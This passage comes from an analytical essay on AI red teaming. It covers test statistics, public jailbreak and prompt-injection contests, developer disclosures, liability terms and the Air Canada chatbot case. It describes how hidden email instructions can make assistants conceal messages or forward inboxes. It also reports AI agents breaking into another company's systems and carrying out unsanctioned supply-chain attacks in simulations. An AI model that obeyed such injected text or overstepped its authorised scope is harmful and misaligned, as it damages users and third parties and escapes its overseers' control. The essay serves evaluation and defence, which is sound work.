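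Red teams usually have to divide their trials among many harms. The Phi-3 operation used over a thousand prompts across its 15 categories, or roughly 70 per category if the team spread them evenly. Even if the model passed all 70 prompts in a category, its true failure rate there could still be about 4%.

Scoring errors weaken the results further. If a scorer misses one failure in five at random, a tester needs 373 trials instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1% of trials. If the scorer always misses a certain kind of failure, more trials won't reveal it.

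An 80% rule is also less strict than it sounds. If a test has 20 runs and requires at least 16 to be safe, an agent that is safe only 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing. If an engineer ran the whole test four times and accepted any pass, the agent would pass about two times in three. More runs per test reduce this risk. With 100 runs and a minimum of 80 safe ones, the same agent would pass less than 2% of the time.

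RAMPART's documentation leaves some doubt about whether the software applies this rule. Both the *pytest Integration* page and Microsoft's *CI Integration* say that a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 80% of trials to be safe, but also that the whole group fails if any trial is unsafe. Under this second rule, the agent that is safe 70% of the time would pass 20 trials less than once in a thousand attempts, and an agent that is safe 99% of the time would still fail about 18% of the time. The two statements would be compatible if the threshold only allowed for trials that ended in a technical error. But Microsoft's announcement describes a policy under which an action "must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs", which suggests that some unsafe runs are acceptable.

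An attacker can exploit the tolerant rule by trying again. If an assistant resists a malicious email 80% of the time, a scammer who sends it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why the attacker can beat the odds

All these calculations assume that the attacker's inputs resemble the testers' inputs. Suppose a tester sends 300 emails and sees no failures. If all 300 are the same email, the 1% bound applies only to that email. If they are different emails generated by PyRIT, the bound applies to the average failure rate across emails that PyRIT would generate in the same way, but a scammer can write a different kind of email.

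Suppose one in every 10,000 possible hidden instructions always works and the rest never do. A tester who picks 300 at random has a 97% chance of missing the one that works. The tester would then report a failure rate below 1%, which is correct because the true average is 0.01%. But an attacker who found the working instruction would succeed every time. If f(x) is the chance that input *x* causes a failure, the tester estimates the average of f(x) over a chosen set of inputs, while the attacker looks for the input with the highest f(x).

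For example, government testers used an encoded jailbreak against Anthropic's filters. Even thousands of safe trials with ordinary text would not have revealed it, and running more would only have narrowed the bound for ordinary text.

The mismatch can also make a product look worse than it is. Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that the failure percentages in their Phi-3 tests are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. Ordinary users would see fewer failures, though a determined attacker might see more.

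Testers can reduce the problem by searching as an attacker would. PyRIT's conversational mode does some of this, since it uses each reply to choose the next attack. If a skilled team searches for six weeks and finds nothing, an attacker with similar skills and tools will probably need a long time too. But this result can't be turned into a failure rate, and it is weak evidence about an attacker who has a year to search or uses a method the team didn't think of. A successful attack is much easier to interpret, because it proves that the tested version can fail in that way.

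## Does red teaming make the released product safer?

A red team can do its job well without making the released product safer. Developers might leave the flaws it reports unrepaired, or repair flaws that no attacker would have used. The evidence that red teaming finds failures is strong. The evidence is mixed on whether developers fix those failures, and there is little evidence on whether people suffer less harm as a result.

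### What invited attackers find

In March 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI opened a month-long public contest to break AI agents, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which was the largest of its kind at the time. The organisers built 44 simulated situations, each with an agent, pretend tools and a rule the agent had to follow. For example, a medical assistant was not supposed to show one patient another patient's records. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, several of them not yet released, and contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Software judged the entries, and contestants could appeal to experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

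Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of those succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Zou and colleagues also calculate success per user session, which gives a higher average of 12.7%. By that measure, attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, and attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time. The gap was wider when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, at 4.2% against 36.8%. Email assistants are exposed to these hidden attacks because they read messages from strangers.

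Gray Swan later ran a harder contest, in which the attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found successful attacks at a steady pace throughout, which suggests that a longer contest would have turned up more.

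The fall from 27.1% to 8.5% or less may not reflect progress, because the two contests used different scenarios and counted success differently, and only the later one required concealment. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as real-world attack rates. Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real scammer usually wouldn't have this information.

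Professional testers get through too. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on evaluations since November 2023. But the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months on some models, UK AISI's Xander Davies said in a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase between model generations at roughly 40-fold, which is probably the same comparison.

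Seven hours isn't long for a determined attacker, and the trend since then is unclear. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Hours of expert time may also become a poor measure as the search for jailbreaks is automated. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

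*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, is the most systematic comparison between developers. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The accompanying press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives the results.

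| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The zeros apply only to this search. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Defences that look strong against a fixed list of attacks do worse against attackers who adapt.

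### Before and after a repair

The best test of a repair would be to run the same attacks on the same model before and after it, then let new attackers try. OpenAI has the most recent published figures here, but its headline numbers compare a new model with an older one. GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, but the two models differ in many ways besides their repairs, and OpenAI wrote the tests.

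OpenAI describes how red teaming findings led to changes. For GPT-5.6, it extended its safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks that its automated red teaming had found, and added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that, as a result, roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity was blocked than with earlier models. Astra's card describes a procedure close to the right one, in which OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked, and then attacked the model with newer automated tools.

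Davies's team took about 5 hours to jailbreak a model for help with biological weapons, but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm, because companies had focused on preventing the first. Davies says a model can therefore look very robust in its system card even though people post its toxic replies online soon after release. The card may be accurate about biology and still mislead a customer worried about harassment.

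Some of the clearest safety fixes came after outside testers found flaws. BrainAI's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a repost of an OpenAI announcement, describes two flaws that American government testers found in ChatGPT Agent. Their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour jailbreak, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

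Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that it says blocks this exploit more than 99% of the time. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to a before-and-after result on a single model, though it covers one exploit and comes from Anthropic. The case also shows how a flaw can harm a developer when somebody else finds it after release.

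### When the results change a release

Testing before release can lead a company to withhold a product, which is harder than repairing a flaw and about as strong a response as testing can produce. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. In those tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

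The case is weaker evidence about red teaming itself, because an agent can overstep its instructions without any attacker, so ordinary testing might have revealed the problem. OpenAI also had unusual reasons for caution after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. A single cancelled release can't show how often a developer goes ahead despite equally bad results, and outsiders rarely hear about those releases.

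In *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, columnist Heath Callahan objects that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in it. But the institute has found such jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a rule against releasing any model that has one would have blocked all of those systems. Finding a jailbreak doesn't settle how much residual risk is acceptable, so a developer needs some other way to decide.

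The original Astra is harder to judge, because two sets of testers looked at different behaviour. OpenAI describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it acts more as its developer intends. In September 2026, UK AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A model can become harder to jailbreak and still become more likely to do something dangerous that nobody asked for, so whether it is safer for a customer depends on which of these risks the customer faces.

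### Testers whose bosses want them to lose

The best evidence on what happens to findings inside companies comes from *Organization Matters*, a set of 17 interviews with people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. Eleven said red teaming happens after the software is built, and four said it happens just before public release. At either stage, a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch, and it makes the people who found it unpopular.

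One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team attacked a weather prediction system. They got into the back end, paused the sensors connected to the AI, and produced fake disaster warnings. Managers at first thought the warnings might make good social media promotion. When they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the testers to stop. The team switched off the monitoring features that the attack had relied on, but the defenders could not repair the underlying weakness in the system's architecture.

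Rules didn't necessarily help. An expert who tested a chatbot for a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. At a social media company, a tester's team divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. A product can pass a keyword test without anyone checking whether it gives dangerous advice in words that aren't on the list. An engineer at an online retailer said regulators punish the worst offender, so her company aimed to be only "the second least" compliant.

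Red teamers may also lack the status to delay a launch, even if they find a flaw. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Being close to the defenders can also make testers less inventive. One interviewee said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the bugs they would expect from that training.

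Other examples were better. A team testing an AI therapy product arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress. Another tester's virtual try-on app initially fell short of the requirements for release on Apple's App Store, and this outside standard gave her findings some force.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience, some were university researchers, and the interviewers found later participants through earlier ones. Large American developers may treat their red teams better. But the pressure comes from testing a nearly finished product that somebody wants to sell, which happens outside China too. I expect the pressure to be weaker where the red team reports to someone other than the product's manager, though the interviews don't test this.

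### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase "security theater" to red teaming, meaning protection that makes people feel safer without making them safer. They studied six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at the DEF CON hacker conference. The organisers followed no shared standard for reporting. They published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only half of the exercises, and released the full set of 38,961 attacks for just one. Developers often didn't report how they had dealt with the problems, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Every exercise found risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

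The effort also varied widely, from six or seven months for some expert teams to about 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowdworkers and conference visitors. People in a hurry went back to easy attacks and didn't try harder ones. Yet a developer can describe either exercise to a regulator as red teaming.

In all six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They don't call the practice useless, but they object to companies and governments offering such a loosely defined activity as the answer to every worry about AI. They acknowledge that they could study only what companies had disclosed, so they wouldn't know if a developer had repaired a flaw thoroughly without telling anyone.

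Some of this has changed since 2024. Gray Swan held its prompt injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with government institutes and major developers as partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers have also compromised on disclosure. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, each developer received the attacks on its own models, the British and American institutes received everything, and the public received 95 attacks that had failed against every closed model. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard listing attacks that a leading model should withstand. GPT-6.1 Astra has been shelved, so it is no longer true that no release has been cancelled.

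The reporting problem remains. Developers don't have to follow FAR.AI's standard, and a refusal rate on OpenAI's private tests can't be compared with another developer's rate on different tests.

Practitioners tend to defend red teaming by pointing to results. Davies attributes the longer jailbreak times to engineering work. His figures help rule out the explanation that smarter models are harder to fool, since scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says that some developers have built protections against much of the problem and others have not. If this work were only for show, the four models on his leaderboard should have done about equally badly, but their results differed.

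This is a good reply to the claim that nothing improves, but a weaker defence of red teaming in particular, because a developer that pays for a strong red team probably also pays for better filters and training. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents from leading AI labs agreed that labs should hire outside red teams before deploying powerful models. That shows what insiders believe, but it doesn't separate the effect of the testing from that of the other spending.

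### Failures outside the model

Majumdar and colleagues, who work in the field, think most red teams test too narrowly. They want testing to include a system's users and the organisation that runs it, and to cover seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

A model test of the email assistant checks whether a hidden instruction can make it forward the inbox. A red team at the design stage would ask why an assistant that reads strangers' mail needs permission to forward anything. Removing that permission protects the user even if a hidden instruction fools the model. For the weather system, the design questions came late, and its defenders were left with a flaw they couldn't repair without rebuilding it.

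Social failures are harder to catch by attacking the model. The therapy product used sound questionnaires from psychologists its developers had invited to help. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent the questionnaires, and long assessments made some anxious. A tester looking for forbidden replies would have approved every question. Another interviewee's company surveyed older people and found that after one false disaster alert from an AI, they were unlikely to trust the technology again, even when a later warning might be true.

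Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument and recommendations but no experiment, so they can't say how much harm the wider approach would prevent. In practice, a team that examines business motives, data, interfaces and retirement plans may never know when it has finished, and a developer could hide a weak attack on the model in a long report about everything else. Majumdar and colleagues are most persuasive on follow-up. They regard red teaming as a performance unless the company tracks each finding, assigns a repair and checks that the repair hasn't created a new problem. This view is closer to that of Feffer and colleagues than to the industry's advertising.

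### From fewer successful attacks to less harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that success rates for prompt injection had been declining. That is encouraging, but a success rate isn't an amount of harm. If attackers make *N* attempts in a year, a share *p* succeeds, and each success costs the victim *L* on average, the total harm is

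H = N × p × L

Suppose scammers send a million malicious emails to users of an assistant in one year. If 5% work and each success costs the victim $20, the total loss is $1 million. The developer's red team finds the weakness, and a repair cuts the success rate to 1%. The next year the assistant is more popular and scammers send ten million emails, so the loss rises to $2 million. Anyone who compared only the two years' losses would conclude that red teaming had failed, but without the repair the second year's loss would have been $10 million.

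Counts of blocked activity have the opposite weakness. OpenAI's tenfold increase in blocked activity for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that it stopped ten times as many criminals, but the count could also include security staff doing legitimate work, or attackers who gave up on Sol and succeeded elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gets a little closer to real use, because it reports safer responses to difficult requests drawn partly from actual traffic. But safer responses don't show what people would have done with worse ones.

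It is hard to claim that red teaming one model reduces harm to the public if attackers can switch to another. In a test by the London group Tech Against Terrorism, all but two of 134 models gave information useful for a mass-casualty attack or for building deadly weapons, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). An attacker refused by one model therefore has many others to try. Users who said they were safety researchers got a usable answer 16.9% of the time, compared with just under 2% for those who said they were terrorists. The group's founder, Adam Hadley, said that a model that responds this way "has not been made safe."

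Prompt injection is different because the victim, not the attacker, chooses the model. A company that moves its staff to an assistant with a 0.5% failure rate gets real protection from a scammer, who can't persuade them to switch back. So red teaming is more likely to reduce harm to a developer's own customers than to limit what a determined criminal can learn from AI in general.

### A study that could settle it

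A useful study would compare similar products that differ only in whether a red team attacked them before release. Deliberately leaving dangerous products untested would be indefensible, but Microsoft's red team, for example, already tests only a small share of the company's new products. It could test all of the riskiest products and choose at random among those near the cut-off for testing. The products not chosen would still get the ordinary review from their own teams, so the study would measure what the expert attackers add to that review.

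Researchers would then count confirmed incidents for a year, including harm to people who never used the product. The people judging each incident shouldn't know which group the product came from. Both groups would also need the same monitoring. Otherwise the tested products might look worse merely because their teams had learned what to watch for, while hidden attacks on the other products, like the one on the contract deadline, would go uncounted.

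Comparing products that were red teamed with products that weren't is feasible for common problems. If 20% of products normally had a serious incident within a year and red teaming halved that to 10%, about 200 products in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one product per operation and about 100 operations a year, Microsoft's team could red team 200 products in two years. If red teaming cut the rate from 2% to 1%, each group would need about 2,300 products, which would take the same team 23 years. Several developers would therefore have to pool their products and agree on what counts as an incident. No study of this kind will work for catastrophes that might happen once or never, so developers will have to rely on attack tests and judgement for those.

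## What does a developer owe its customers?

Developers test a model before they know what customers will build with it. Suppose a travel agency builds an email assistant on another company's model. The agency writes the assistant's standing instructions, connects it to staff mailboxes and the booking database, and allows it to send mail. The model's red team never saw this setup, but the worst attacks depend on it. For example, an attacker can use a hidden instruction to steal passport scans only if the assistant has access to them.

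Customers can build too many different products for the developer to imitate and attack them all. If an assistant has ten optional tools, customers can switch them on in 1,024 combinations. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs 1% of the time, the developer would need to run 299 trials on each combination, or about 306,000 trials for one malicious email. The agency uses only one combination and knows which one.

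Pete Bryan, the technical lead of Microsoft's AI red team, similarly told CSO Online that model providers can't solve the problem of AI risk for their customers, so businesses that deploy AI need some way to test it themselves.

### Who can test and fix each part

| Part of the email assistant | Who can test it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in mail | The developer, with and without safeguards; the agency, only through the finished assistant | The developer |
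| The developer's filters | The developer, which can see their scores; the agency, which sees only what they block | The developer |
| The assistant's standing instructions | The agency | The agency |
| The mail and records it can read | The agency | The agency |
| Its permission to send, forward or delete | The agency | The agency |
| What staff do with its summaries | The agency | The agency, through training and review |

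In the formula for yearly harm, N × p × L, the developer has the most influence over p, the success rate, and the agency over L, the average loss. Suppose each of the 200 staff gets one malicious email a week and 0.5% of these emails work, which was the lowest rate in Gray Swan's harder contest. That makes about 50 successful attacks a year, though contest rates are a poor guide to real ones. Those attacks would produce 50 misleading summaries if the assistant can only write summaries, but could expose 50 inboxes if it can forward mail. A better model might cut the number of successful attacks to 10, but only the agency can remove the assistant's permission to forward mail.

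Anthropic's *Usage Policy* turns part of this division into rules. A customer that uses the company's Claude models to recommend medical treatment must have a qualified person review the advice before a patient relies on it. If Claude controls dangerous equipment, the customer must enforce limits on speed, force or dose through the equipment itself or a controller that works independently of the model. Customers therefore can't rely on the model to enforce those limits, and avoiding such reliance is good advice for the email assistant too.

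The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement with business customers goes further, making the customer "solely responsible" for judging whether the model's output is accurate and suitable. To do that well, a customer needs to know what the developer tested, what risk remains, and what flaws or changes appear later. It also needs permission and the means to attack its own product.

One objection is that businesses can protect themselves by negotiating or buying from someone else, and that they may pay less because they carry more of the risk. This is partly true of a large bank, since a signed order form overrides the standard terms in OpenAI's agreement. A start-up that clicks "I agree" gets the standard terms. When agreeing a price, neither business can account for a flaw that only the developer knows about.

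### What system cards tell a business

Developers tell customers about their tests mainly through system cards and similar reports. Three reports from 2026 give different kinds of information: a 91.5% refusal rate in cyber jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, a roughly tenfold increase in blocked activity for GPT-5.6, and a risk rating of "moderate or lower" for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with safeguards on.

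A bank that worries about an employee using the model to write malware can learn something from Astra's refusal rate. The travel agency learns little from it about scam emails, because a model can refuse a criminal's typed request and still obey an instruction hidden in a message. The tenfold increase is harder to use, because a security firm can't tell from it how often the new classifiers will block its legitimate work.

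Meta's rating comes closest to a statement of residual risk, but the agency can't use "moderate or lower" to estimate how many inboxes might be leaked. Meta is more helpful about Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, because it admits that it repeated only some tests, so customers know that older results may not carry over.

OpenAI keeps its test prompts private, so customers can't run them against their own products. The usual reason for withholding such details is that attackers also read system cards. This is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak that nobody has fixed. Even after a fix, the same trick may work on another company's model.

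The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason for withholding success rates than for withholding the attacks themselves. Gray Swan's researchers published each model's rate in their second contest while keeping most of the attacks private. A scammer could use the rates to find the weakest assistant, but could also find it by sending a few hundred emails. A customer that has signed a year's contract can't try other assistants so easily.

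It seems right for developers to disclose gaps in their testing, because the customers who need this information are the least likely to discover it themselves. Microsoft, for example, named the four languages in which it tested its Phi-3.5 models. The decision is difficult because a developer that admits it never tested in Welsh tells attackers where to start. But an attacker can try a phrase in 20 languages in an afternoon, while a travel agency in Cardiff might never think to ask whether the model was tested in Welsh.

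Developers could also share more in confidence. Once a year, OpenAI gives customers who ask in writing its latest independent audit reports on its security policies and controls, which they must keep confidential. It could share a fuller account of its red teaming on the same terms, including attack rates for each kind of tool and a list of known weaknesses. That account should leave out working attacks, because a criminal can become a customer.

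### When a flaw appears or the model changes

Under the same agreement, OpenAI must email a customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give thirty days' notice. But an update can make a model both more useful and easier to fool. If the new version follows instructions more readily, including a scammer's, the service has lost no functionality and the clause doesn't apply.

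Customers can also leave if OpenAI updates its security measures in a way that materially weakens them as a whole. The five days then run from the update itself, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to announce it, so customers may get no warning. By contrast, OpenAI normally gives at least thirty days' notice of a contract change that it decides materially affects a customer's rights or obligations.

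Early notice can also help attackers. During the roughly four months Microsoft took to repair the EchoLeak flaw, a detailed warning would have shown attackers how to steal data from Copilot. A vaguer warning, advising customers to keep outside email away from the assistant for now, would have revealed less and still let cautious customers protect themselves. Some attackers would still have inferred where to look, so the choice depends on how long the repair will take. It makes sense to say nothing until a one-day repair, like OpenAI's on ChatGPT Agent, is finished, but four months is a long time to leave customers exposed without a warning.

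A developer should also tell customers when it repairs a model's safeguards. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the UK institute's jailbreak, and each update could have changed how customers' products behaved. Customers who aren't told about an update don't know when to retest. They can test on a schedule instead, as Microsoft recommends, but with monthly tests a new weakness could go undetected for up to a month.

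### Permission to attack your own product

The travel agency has to send its assistant hidden instructions to find out whether it resists them. OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its agreement has no exception for customers who test their own products. Its terms for US government buyers include the same ban. Read literally, the rule prohibits a test only if it gets past a safeguard, which is when the result would be most useful to both companies.

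If a customer breaks the rule, OpenAI can suspend its service. The customer also loses its protection against claims for indirect losses, such as OpenAI's lost profits. The agreement normally limits each side's total liability, but the limit doesn't apply to "willful misconduct", and a lawyer could argue that a deliberate jailbreak qualifies. OpenAI may never have pursued a customer for a good-faith test, but a cautious legal department would still ask for written permission.

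Anthropic bans jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization", including for customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. It also allows security testing on "systems you own or operate", but only as an exception to its rule against breaking into computers. The agency operates the assistant, while Anthropic owns the model inside it, so it is unclear whether the policy allows the agency to test the assistant this way. The agency could reduce the risk of breaking the policy with a test that doesn't request harmful output, such as an email that tells the assistant to put the word "pineapple" in its summary. If the word appears, the assistant has followed a stranger's instruction.

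Developers have reason to impose these bans because a customer's test and a criminal's attack can look identical, and anyone can claim to be a tester. In Tech Against Terrorism's trial, users who said they were safety researchers got far more dangerous answers than those who said they were terrorists. A general exception for testing would give every attacker an excuse.

But a business customer has an account and a payment record, and a developer could ask it to register a test account and a test date. Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic already checks people who use Claude for security work and may relax its safeguards for them. It could make a similar arrangement for customers who want to attack their own products. This duty probably requires the least from a developer of the four, since a paragraph in the contract would cover most of it.

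Microsoft has gone further by selling a tool that attacks models on its own platform. The sample code in Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) runs the tool against an OpenAI model hosted on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft therefore shows its customers how to run jailbreaks against an OpenAI model, even though OpenAI forbids its own direct customers to bypass the safeguards.

### A red team for rent

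The AI Red Teaming Agent is part of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI products. It supplies a set of harmful requests, uses PyRIT to turn them into attacks on the customer's product, and produces a scorecard with an attack success rate for each type of harm.

When Microsoft launched the service in April 2025, it tested for harmful content such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. That November, Microsoft (2025) added tests for agents. In one, the service pairs an innocent request with a fake email that contains an attack, then checks whether the agent leaks data or does something forbidden. This is very close to the test the travel agency needs. The service also drafts a list of forbidden and high-risk actions, such as password changes and payments. Someone at the customer's company has to confirm or edit the list before the test begins.

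The tool has large gaps, though. According to Microsoft's documentation, *AI Red Teaming Agent*, it can test agents hosted on Foundry that use Microsoft's own cloud tools. It doesn't support agents built elsewhere or tools from other companies, and it can't test an agent that calls functions the customer wrote. If the agency's programmers wrote the function that looks up bookings, the tool can't test it, and the model's developer couldn't have tested it either.

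The test for leaked data works only in English and with a single message, and it looks for recognisable formats such as account numbers. An assistant could therefore pass even if it revealed in ordinary prose that a client was travelling for cancer treatment. In the cloud version, Microsoft removes the harmful inputs from the results so that staff don't have to read disturbing material, but an engineer who can't see an attack will find it harder to reproduce it and fix the flaw.

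Microsoft offers the scorecard to help customers decide whether a product is ready for release. The tool is still in preview, and Microsoft supplies it without a service guarantee and doesn't recommend it for production use. In the documentation, Microsoft warns of false positives and makes customers solely responsible for obeying the law. It also advises them to have human experts analyse the results, but many small companies don't employ such experts.

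Even so, an imperfect scan helps a company that would otherwise test nothing. In a survey by MIT Technology Review Insights that Microsoft cites, 54% of businesses evaluated generative AI models by hand, and 26% had begun to automate the work or did so consistently. Cost may hold some of them back. Microsoft charges by the amount of scoring a customer uses, so customers pay more when they repeat each attack hundreds of times, as they must to get statistically reliable results. Charging for a service is reasonable, but charging customers to find flaws in the developer's own model makes little sense. A developer could at least refund the cost of tests that reveal such flaws.

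### Who pays when the assistant fails

OpenAI supplies its services "as is" and doesn't guarantee that output will be accurate or that "defects will be corrected". But in its *Security Measures*, it promises to have its services penetration-tested for ordinary software flaws at least once a year and to fix what the testers find on a timetable that suits the risk. OpenAI could make a similar promise about flaws in a model's behaviour. It can't promise to eliminate jailbreaks, but it could, for instance, commit to investigating each report and telling the customer whether a fix is coming.

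OpenAI's customer agreement gives one warranty, that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. It defines documentation to include anything OpenAI makes publicly available as documentation, so a system card might count, and a false claim in the card could then break the contract. But by accurately reporting a refusal rate of 91.5%, OpenAI promises customers nothing about the attacks that get through.

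The agreement also limits what either company can owe the other, in most cases to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the agency pays $2,000 a month and a flaw in the model costs it $300,000, it can recover at most $24,000, and only if it can show that OpenAI broke the agreement. The limit has exceptions, including gross negligence. It also doesn't apply if an outsider sues OpenAI over the agency's assistant, in which case the agency has to cover OpenAI's costs and damages in full. OpenAI protects customers in this way mainly against intellectual property claims.

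OpenAI replaced this version of the agreement in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. The new version keeps the clause on defects, and the automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the same twelve-month limit. Disputes still go to private arbitration. Product liability law may override some of these terms.

### The Air Canada chatbot

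On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,630 and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

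In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers held that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

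Air Canada also claimed that its contract with passengers protected it, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant part of the contract. Rivers therefore didn't decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked, but he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. That view is in tension with Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, who must tell their users not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them. Such a warning might have weakened Moffatt's case, but it would also have left the chatbot with little use.

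The decision offers little guidance about companies that build models. No developer was a party, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation took place about three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may well have been repeating a sentence that an employee had written. The evidence doesn't establish that AI invented the policy, though people often cite the case as an example of that. The law academic Steve Hedley called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

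The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada supports the view that a business is responsible to its own customers for what its chatbot tells them. If Air Canada had built the chatbot on OpenAI's model under the 2025 agreement, it would still have had to pay Moffatt and would have had little chance of recovering the money from OpenAI. That seems fair for a mistake about fares, because Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it in a few minutes, while OpenAI would have had no reason to know the policy.

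A hidden instruction in an email is different, because the main weakness is in the model and only the developer can repair it. If the travel agency had given its assistant few permissions and tested what it could, the agency would have a much stronger case for asking the developer to share the loss. The case would be stronger still if the developer had known about the weakness and had not disclosed it.

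## What does a developer owe people who are neither its staff nor its customers?

The travel agency with the email assistant has a contract with the model's developer, though most of the terms favour the developer. A researcher who tests the same model from outside has only an ordinary user's agreement, which usually forbids the test. The people who write to the agency have no agreement with the developer, and neither does a company whose servers the developer's agents break into during a test.

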